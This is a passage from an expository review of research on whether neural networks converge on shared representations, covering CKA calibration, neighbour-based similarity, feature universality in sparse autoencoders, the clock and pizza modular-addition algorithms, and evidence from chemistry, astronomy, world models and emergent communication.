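The first is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. If a layer has more dimensions than there are items in the test, even random vectors will make each item similar to itself and to hardly any other. CKA will therefore give two such layers a high score whatever the networks have learned. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA score of randomly paired items. For random vectors with as many dimensions as there are items, the average is about 0.5. Some models in this debate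 have eight times as many dimensions as there are pictures in the test.

The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) however wide the layers are. But depth can inflate any score if researchers report only the highest one across all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 and 40 layers have 960 pairs, and the best of 960 chance results will look better than the best of 100.

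Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, which destroys any real correspondence, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

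A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking of the language models. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and other global measures fell similarly, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall shape of the space. They found no agreement on distances, even between close neighbours.

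*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA scores. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and untrained models scored 0.864 while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper takes this to mean that learning drives networks apart, but the score expected by chance might be higher for untrained networks. Either way, a score of 0.6 doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing.

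Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can also remove a real trend. The threshold depends on whichever layers score highest by chance, which need not be the layers that match. As language models grow, some of their layers use many more dimensions, and the threshold can rise faster than the true score. Among models from the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, larger language models still tended to have higher calibrated CKA scores. So the agreement about neighbours remains after the correction, but it is still unclear whether the overall shape of the space converges.

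### Ten neighbours out of fifteen million

Gröger and colleagues had kept the original 1,024 pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen with more pictures. Co-author Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, had advised three of the four MIT researchers and told Quanta Magazine that he thought they were wrong.

Two models may agree on a small collection of captioned pictures only because it offers few possible matches. If the collection contains just two cars, both models will probably put them together. With thousands of cars, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make.

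Koepke and colleagues compared which items DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, represent as nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 items, the models shared on average 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours and agreed on the single nearest 5.8% of the time. Among 15 million items, these figures fell to 0.8% and 0.1%. An overlap of 0.8% is still thousands of times higher than chance. Many of the single nearest neighbours the models still agreed on were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

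But when *k* was always 1% of the items, or about 10 for the original pictures and 150,000 for the largest collection, the score stayed about the same. Both results are legitimate answers to different questions.

If two maps of a country each have random errors of about a kilometre and both show the same 100 towns, they will agree on almost every town's ten nearest neighbours. If they show every house instead, they will agree on very few of each house's ten nearest neighbours, even though the maps are just as accurate. As more places are marked, a fixed *k* covers a smaller area around each place, while a proportional *k* covers an area with the same share of all the places.

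One argument for a proportional *k* is that a score should depend on the networks, not on the number of pictures in the test. Shi and colleagues support this with a theorem showing that a larger collection at fixed *k* compares the networks over shorter distances, so at least part of the fall in the score comes from the change of scale. Someone who prefers a fixed *k* can reply that the hypothesis predicts an eventual *single* representation, and two identical representations would agree over short distances as well as long ones. On this reading, the fall shows how fine-grained the agreement is.

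The map example doesn't show how large the errors are. Koepke and colleagues give a sense of this by also comparing models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption about 60% of the time, and this barely changed as the collection grew to a million. For two sizes of DINOv2, agreement was between 35% and 45%. Over the same range, pairs of the same kind lost at most half their agreement, while pairs of vision and language models lost nearly all of it. So the score doesn't have to collapse at fine scales. Models that learn from the same kind of data agree on a lot of detail, unlike models that learn from different kinds.

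This also means that the Aristotelian hypothesis is local only compared with CKA. The neighbourhoods that were still similar after calibration contain ten of the 1,024 items, about 1% of the collection, which is more like a broad category such as "vehicles" than a close match.

The link with capability also depends on scale. Among a million pictures, better language models no longer matched the vision model noticeably better when *k* was 10, but they did when *k* was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pictures. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' scores worse than guessing their average would, because the scores had levelled off. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. This is decent but not decisive evidence against steady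 progress towards one representation, because only the language models improved. A better vision model might have allowed higher scores, although Koepke and colleagues got the same result with all four sizes of DINOv2 they tried.

Missing information explains only part of the gap between pictures and text. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write new captions of about 500 words for the Wikipedia pictures. The scores rose, as Huh and colleagues would expect, but they still fell as the collection grew. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, lengthening the captions stopped raising the scores after 100 to 250 words.

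The ImageNet results also suggest that vision and language models agree more on how classes relate to each other than on how individual pictures do. When the researchers averaged the representations in each class and compared how the models arranged the classes, a vision model and a language model had a correlation of 0.79, fairly close to the 0.94 of the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared the order of the distances between all individual pictures, agreement across the two kinds of model was only 51% to 58% of that between vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model have detailed structure but arrange the details differently. That seems broadly right, though one result fits less neatly. Within a single class, agreement across the two kinds was 77% to 85% of that between vision models, higher than for the whole collection.

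### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score differs from CKA in two ways. It is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If one holds up better than the other after calibration, either difference could be the reason.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. This required a global measure that ignores distances, so the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In the toy example, the vision model's tree runs from dog to wolf to cat to shark to jellyfish, and the language model's runs from cat to dog to wolf to shark to jellyfish. The trees share two of their four links (dog–wolf and shark–jellyfish), so the overlap is 0.5.

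On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. The overlap also closely tracked the neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that the pattern of links converges globally as well as locally.

They then added distances by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight,

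$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ (here a tolerance, not Gröger and colleagues' threshold) sets how strict the test is. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for practically nothing when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept about 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the overlap between trees kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

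Some loss was inevitable, since a stricter test can only lower the score. But the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, both locally and globally, which is more informative. Larger models increasingly agree on which items belong together, but much less on exactly how far apart they are.

The global half of this conclusion is weaker than the rest. Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The overlap between trees therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score at *k* = 1, which would explain why the two measures follow each other so closely. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased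 with size.

They also offer an explanation for why the order of distances could converge when the distances themselves don't. They prove that in a simple model world, two networks with different contrastive training goals can learn exactly the same order of distances from the same data. One network then compresses large distances more than small ones, relative to the other. The two networks have all the same neighbours and links, but their CKA score stays below 1 however much data they are trained on. This disagreement would be fairly harmless. But several of the theorems' predictions failed in experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so it's unclear how much of the real disagreement is of this kind.

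### What an interpreter gains

Vision and language models have similar structure at a coarse scale. They sort pictures and captions into broadly the same regions, much more than chance would explain, and the match improves in better models, up to a point. Models trained on the same kind of data also match in much of the detail. No one has shown that networks in general approach a single representation, which by Huh and colleagues' mathematics would require the distance between every pair of inputs to be the same in all of them.

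This only partly meets the least demanding of the three levels of intelligibility and does not meet the other two. None of the scores is a translation into human concepts, and whether shared relations could ever determine what a state represents is a separate question.

An explanation that a person can use requires still more, as the two-question network in *Representation biases* showed. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similar result on a larger scale. The language models it compared were most alike in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

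Isola and Efros disagree about what researchers should look for next. Isola told Quanta Magazine that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals", while Efros thinks the differences between models reveal more. Isola may well be right if the goal is a theory of why networks learn what they do. But someone interpreting a particular network could already guess that it separates animals from buildings. They most need to know about the finer distinctions, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

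## Do networks learn the same features and algorithms?

Similarity scores describe how a network arranges a whole collection of inputs. Interpretability researchers mostly study smaller parts, such as single features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting circles by combining curve detectors. If different networks contain the same parts, working out a circuit in one network helps researchers understand the others.

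In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called this idea universality and said it was speculative. Researchers already knew that the first layer of an image network learns to detect edges. Olah and colleagues added curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved boundary at a particular angle. They found these in every serious image network they examined closely, including networks of different designs and some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. But they had compared only a couple of simple features, and they called the evidence "anecdotal".

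"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares the question to one in biology. If every species had cells with completely different components, it might not make sense to study cells in general. Likewise, if universality is mostly false, researchers will have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is true in its strongest form, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

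### Do researchers just notice what they recognise?

A curve is the sort of thing a person would look for. Someone who inspects thousands of neurons and remembers the ones that make sense will find familiar features in every network, whether or not those features are typical. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that many interpretability studies rely on human intuition to judge whether an explanation is good.

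Intuitions about what a neuron detects can also change. *Zoom In* says that a neuron responding to both cats and cars was not detecting anything they had in common, but Cammarata, the paper's second author, now argues that it was.

Olah and colleagues also worked out how earlier neurons combined to detect a curve. When they set the connection strengths by hand to do the same thing, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They also found high-low frequency detectors, which they hadn't expected. These respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They also turned up in several networks. So researchers can notice unfamiliar features, but they still choose which ones to compare. Listing features automatically should make that choice depend less on their own judgment.

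### Matching features between language models

Sparse autoencoders provide such lists, but feature 500 in one list does not correspond to feature 500 in another, so researchers first have to match the features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two language models and paired the features whose activity rose and fell together. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models.

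For the middle layers of two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for features paired at random. That measure allows one model's space to be stretched to fit the other's. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above the random score of about 0.0004.

However, the researchers discarded most of the feature pairs before calculating these scores. They removed features that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result is good evidence that matching features are also arranged similarly, but it doesn't show that most features match. The pairing method also required the models being compared to split text into words and word fragments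 in the same way.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids the pairing problem by training a single autoencoder for four language models. Adapters convert each model's activations into a common format, and the autoencoder represents each input with 32 active features out of 32,768. Given the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The figure was the same for a fifth model that the autoencoder was not trained on. One feature responded to words for nationalities in all the models shown, even when the words were different.

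This is a better result for universality, but the adapters produce some of the agreement. It shows that a fairly simple converter can translate the models' activations into shared terms, which would be very useful to an interpreter. It is weaker evidence that each model would have produced the same list of features on its own.

### The same network, twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting values.

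Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the overall match as close as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between its direction and its partner's was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical. For a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

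Many of the unshared features had poor explanations, but one clearly responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

This makes comparisons between networks hard to interpret. If an autoencoder can't find most of the same features in the same network twice, a missing match between two networks may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. The overlap also depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoders. It was lower for longer lists of features and higher after more training. Earlier studies that used shorter lists and an older design found an overlap above 90%.

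Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation that makes the low overlap less worrying. They found that many unstable features, which don't reappear from run to run, come from autoencoders finding the same small region of the network's space but dividing it up along different lines. In the same way, two surveyors can describe the same field, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west. The features that did reappear carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

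So networks may share more than a count of matching features suggests. But people name features rather than regions, and some of those names will depend on which autoencoder they happened to train.

### Adding on a circle

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about autoencoders by studying networks small enough to understand completely. Their favourite example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock the numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees. The number at 60 degrees is 2, so 5 + 9 = 2.

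A network can do this by storing each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which makes 5 the point (−0.87, 0.5) and 9 the point (0, −1). It can then add the angles using the school formulas

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y.$$

These give the point (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees. The network compares this point with the point for each possible answer and picks the closest match.

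Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used clocks with 59 numbers. Neighbouring numbers are about 6 degrees apart, so a wrong answer can score nearly as well as the right one. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one network, counting up by one meant moving 17 places around one circle and 3 places around another. The numbers next to 20 were therefore 13 and 27 on the first circle, but 0 and 40 on the second. Of these five numbers, only 20 scores highly on both.

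Earlier researchers had found this "clock" algorithm in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The algorithm requires the network to multiply its two inputs, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that adjusts how much it takes from each part of the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a similar transformer but fixed its attention so that both numbers always counted equally. It still learned to add, using a method they called the "pizza" algorithm.

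The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. The point halfway between 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the angle for 2. Any pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees. The points near this line form two opposite slices, like those of a pizza, and the network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

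This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 10 and the midpoint of 1 and 7 are both the centre, although on a 12-hour clock 4 + 10 = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 33% of sums right. With three circles, the pizza network got 91% right and the clock network got 100%. Extra circles help the pizza network because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

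The two networks also differed in their outputs. The pizza network was more confident when its two input numbers were close together on the circle, while the clock network's confidence hardly depended on this distance. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the pizza network doubled the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later set out to explain how its neurons do this. It describes a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes a small slice of a total.

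Changing the network's attention strength or width could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circular representations at all. If networks learn different algorithms for adding two numbers, they seem unlikely to learn the same one for anything more complicated.

### One algorithm or several?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had already found mixed results on a wider set of tasks. They trained networks to combine the operations in a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. Given two reorderings, the network had to output the result of doing one after the other. They reported that the networks turned each operation into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplied the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this method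 is the clock algorithm.

For the five cards, a network can choose from several sets of matrices. The simplest set records only whether a reordering takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most used two sets and some used more, but which sets they used varied between networks. The networks didn't reliably favour the simpler sets. The researchers took this as evidence for *weak* universality, meaning that all the networks drew on one family of circuits, but against *strong* universality, which would require them all to learn the same circuits.

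Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reported a different algorithm. They concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into sets called cosets (all those that put the ace on top, for example) and work out which sets the answer belongs to. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to unify much of the two explanations. To test the explanations, they turned each one into a program meant to prove how accurate a network is without checking every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while those based on the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. So two research teams can report different algorithms when the networks are doing the same thing.

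McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that this is what happened with the clock and the pizza. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. Only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets. Because 59 is prime, it can't be factored like this, but a circle still narrows the answer to a few numbers that are close together on it, such as 13, 20 and 27. Combining several circles leaves one answer. McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a general plan that networks can carry out in different ways.

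They originally expected networks to use the exact theorem, and they loosened the idea when the networks didn't. This should make us a little suspicious, because a loose enough description will fit anything. But their looser version does predict that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, so a clock ten times as large would need only a few more circles. Their experiments confirmed this for clocks of very different sizes.

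In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' original networks, looking at all the first-layer neurons belonging to one circle together instead of one at a time. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs formed a nearly identical flat disc, which is the shape the pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. The two original networks still differ in their outputs, and that difference needs an explanation.

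A simpler network, which received its two numbers side by side, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus represents both angles separately, and flattening it produces the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count these as versions of one universal shape. That grouping is mathematically fair, but flattening loses information, and they note that the torus network is more efficient.

Whether networks learn the same algorithm therefore depends on how closely you look:

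| Level of description | Do networks that learn modular addition agree? |
|---|---|
| The task | Yes, they all give the right sums |
| The general plan | Probably, since they combine several circles that each narrow down the answer |
| The shape in the first layer | Partly: a disc in clock and pizza networks, a torus in one other design |
| The particular circles | No, these vary with the random seed |

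Any networks that succeed are guaranteed to agree at the top of the table, so we learn nothing from that agreement about how they work. The general plan is much more informative, because a researcher can use it to work out what to look for in a network that nobody has studied. But it isn't enough to predict which sums a pizza network will get wrong if one of its circles is damaged. That depends on which numbers are opposite each other on the remaining circles, which the researcher can only find out by looking inside that network.

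### Similar representations, different reasoning?

Nobody can yet describe how a large language model reasons in this much detail. *Convergence Without Understanding* used less direct evidence to test whether models that represent problems alike also reason alike. It compared 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. The main analysis used 14 of the models, with the two largest as a check. The study calculated CKA scores for each pair of models from the activations at the last word or word fragment of each problem. It found three gaps between representation and reasoning.

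The models were more alike on problems that few of them solved. The average similarity score was 0.897 for problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 for problems that at least 10 solved. The neighbour score showed the same pattern. The researchers think that on hard problems the models' attention spreads out over the whole text, which blurs the differences between the models. But the gap was negligible for common sense, and it was reversed for mathematics, where the score was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

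The models were also much more alike early in their processing than late. The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average score was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If this is right, an explanation of how one model reads a problem should apply to other models much better than an explanation of how it reaches an answer. However, the study also reports a score of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The late layers also prepare the next piece of text, and models from different families divide text into different pieces, so some of the drop may have little to do with reasoning.

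The researchers' last conclusion is that the models share information that predicts whether their answers are correct, but hardly use it. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly also worked on another, with 66% accuracy. When the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a second version of the test. This is the weakest of the three results. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe added only about three percentage points. The 1.5% figure came from five problems, the only ones that all 14 models had solved. A model could also represent a problem's difficulty without using it to choose an answer, in which case removing it would change little however the model reasoned.

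The study also has broader limits. The researchers didn't correct their CKA scores for chance, even though untrained models scored higher than trained ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Most importantly, the researchers never worked out what algorithm any of the models used. They inferred different reasoning from differences in activations, but the clock and pizza algorithms show how easily two networks can look different in detail while following the same general plan.

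The exception for mathematics may be the most useful result for anyone hoping that models share methods. The researchers suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas there are many good ways to answer a question about science or everyday life. They admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but it can be tested. If it is right, models should also become more alike as they succeed at formal logic.

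## Do networks converge on the world or on the human record of it?

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. Huh and colleagues argued that a vision model and a language model share no quirks of data, so any similarity between them probably comes from the world. But people both photograph and write about dogs and weddings more often than drains. They also build cameras to record roughly the light that human eyes can see. So the two models might represent dogs similarly because people pay attention to dogs and sort them the same way in pictures and in words.

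Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, develop this human-record explanation. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and has reason to care about. A bee's Umwelt includes the ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. They argue that a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its design, training data and goals. The networks in these studies all have much the same Umwelt, because people took the pictures, named the categories and borrowed parts of the design from the brain's visual system. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise finds the evidence compatible with a weaker claim than convergence on reality, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

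The world still matters under the human-record explanation, because there would be no photographs of dogs without dogs. The explanation differs from the Platonic hypothesis mainly in what it predicts for systems that learn without the human record.

| Comparison | If networks converge on the world | If they converge on the human record |
|---|---|---|
| A network that learned from everyday photographs and one that learned without any human record | Increasingly alike as both improve, even in fine distinctions | Alike in some basics, with a gap that improvement doesn't close |
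| Two networks that learned from the same non-human data | Alike | Alike |
| Remaining differences between capable networks | Mostly errors, which shrink as networks improve | Systematic, following data, senses and goals |

Two networks trained on the same non-human data should be similar under either explanation, so finding that they are similar doesn't help much in deciding between the two. Unfortunately, this is the easiest kind of test to run.

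Bosch and colleagues rely heavily on animals to show that differences are systematic. Mantis shrimps have up to sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. These are adaptations rather than failed attempts at human vision. But Huh and colleagues apply their hypothesis only to systems that do many tasks well, so a specialised moth is a weak counterexample. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not have human representations. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute, because they predict partial agreement without specifying how much.

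### What overlapping data does

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether shared data makes networks' representations more similar. They trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples that the two networks in each pair had in common. With few exceptions, more overlap produced more similar representations.

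They also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. The networks became more alike as their tasks overlapped more. This supports one of Huh and colleagues' three pressures towards convergence, which they had argued for only in theory.

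So each explanation has a real mechanism behind it. Li, Vu and colleagues found the strongest relationship when both data and task overlapped, as they do for most commercial language models. But even their pairs of networks with no pictures in common drew on the same collection, so the experiment can show the effect of sharing particular examples but not of sharing a human point of view. Both networks in each pair also had the same design.

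Agreement between vision and language models also varies from picture to picture. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*. They rotated the spaces of four vision models to match each other as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the models still placed each of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. On the pictures where the vision models agreed most, those models were up to twice as similar to language models as on a random selection. Nobody has yet worked out what these pictures have in common. If they mostly show things that people have a ready word for, that would support the human-record explanation.

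### Molecules, materials and proteins

Chemistry offers better evidence, because a crystal's energy doesn't depend on human taste. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, and others as a set of atoms at positions in space.

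On small molecules, some of these string and position models were more alike than any pair of vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had reported. This is impressive, but the test was favourable because the molecules were all close to their lowest-energy shape, so the string contained most of the information that the positions did. Strings and positions therefore came much closer than captions and photographs do to the one-to-one views that Huh and colleagues' proof assumes.

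Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model. Shared training data is an obvious alternative explanation, because the best model and many of the others had trained on the collection that supplied the test materials. But the trend also appeared within families of models with the same design and training data, which is harder to explain by shared data.

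Edamadaka and colleagues then arranged the models in a family tree by similarity. On familiar materials, models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models of the same design trained on different datasets. The human-record explanation predicts this kind of systematic difference, although here the record is a database of crystals.

The researchers then tested models of materials on large, complex molecules of a kind missing from most of the models' training data. Nearly all the models predicted badly, but by measures of overall arrangement their representations were more alike than before, and the models now grouped by design instead of training data. The representations had collapsed into similar ones that left out important chemical information. High similarity is therefore not always a sign that models have found something real, and researchers also need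 to check that the models' predictions are accurate.

The chemistry results also depend partly on the human record. Much of the training data came from simulations that use human-devised approximations to quantum mechanics. Models that learn from the same simulations could converge on the errors in those approximations as well as on the physics.

### Galaxies through different telescopes

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten families of models on pictures of galaxies. Nearly all of the models had learned from everyday images or text. Without any further training, the larger models generally contained more information about each galaxy's distance, the total mass of its stars and how quickly it was forming new ones.

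Models with more of this information also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. As with Gröger and colleagues, this held for the neighbour score after correction for chance, but generally not for CKA. It held even when Borrell and colleagues compared the image models with a model trained on spectra rather than images. A spectrum records a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength and has almost nothing in common with a picture except the galaxy itself. When they removed the directions that carried the three physical properties from 21 pairs of models, similarity fell in every pair, while removing random directions didn't lower it.

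This is probably the best evidence for convergence on the world. People's interests might explain why pictures and captions of dogs match, but they can't explain why a galaxy's picture should match its spectrum. The DINOv3 family of vision models was an exception. Its larger models were usually less similar in these comparisons, and the researchers left the family out of most later tests after seeing this. They point out that the smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one large model. As these smaller models increased in size, they became more similar to the large model and less similar to models outside the family.

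A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), reported a less encouraging result. It tested 36 models, comparing each one's representations of the same galaxies as observed by different instruments. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement about neighbours than expected by chance in at least one layer. But larger models didn't show more agreement once the researchers controlled for layer width and model type.

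They also trained probes to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On new galaxies from the same telescope, the average score was 0.50. On pictures of the same kind of galaxy from the other telescope, every probe did worse than guessing the average, with a median score of −1.43. The model had grouped similar galaxies together in both cases, but it hadn't encoded their distance in the same way. Each instrument had affected the representation, and people chose the instruments. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that a converter trained to match the two surveys might fix the problem.

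### Models that predict what happens next

In robotics, a world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. This seems to depend less on human categories than labelling photographs does. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues built several world models for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and manipulating a rope. Each model combined a ready-made vision network, which stayed fixed, with a new predictor that learned to forecast the vision network's next output.

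The vision networks had learned in different ways, so the predictors started from different descriptions of the same scene. After one round of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that supplied their input. By the tenth round, the predictors had often become more alike again, and in several tasks they had also become less like their own vision networks. So their later similarity did not come only from their input.

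The exception was the predictor attached to ResNet, an older design of vision network. The others all used transformers, and they grew more alike while the ResNet one stayed different. It was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks, but poor planning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the maze it did about as well as several of the transformer models and was still the least like the others.

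Li, Ma and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small converters to connect them. In the maze, the best combination still succeeded 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, that combination succeeded 62% of the time, and two others succeeded 2% of the time or less. A shared goal can evidently lead networks to form partly interchangeable representations. But we can't infer from this what would happen without the human record, because the vision networks had all learned from ordinary images before the experiment began. The predictors also had the same design, and their similarity didn't keep rising with longer training.

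### Codes that agents invent for themselves

Agents that invent their own signals have no human language to copy. In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained two networks to play a guessing game using invented symbols. One saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and answered questions from the other, which had to find out two of these properties. When the answerer had 64 symbols, it could give each of the 64 possible objects its own symbol, which made the questions pointless. The pair solved the task almost perfectly with a code that had no symbols for "red" or "square". Separate symbols for separate properties emerged only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and made it forget each exchange before the next.

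In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that their networks gave the longest messages to the most common inputs, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. Long messages were easier for the receiving network to tell apart, and the training did not penalize the sender for length. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages, the code became more like a human one.

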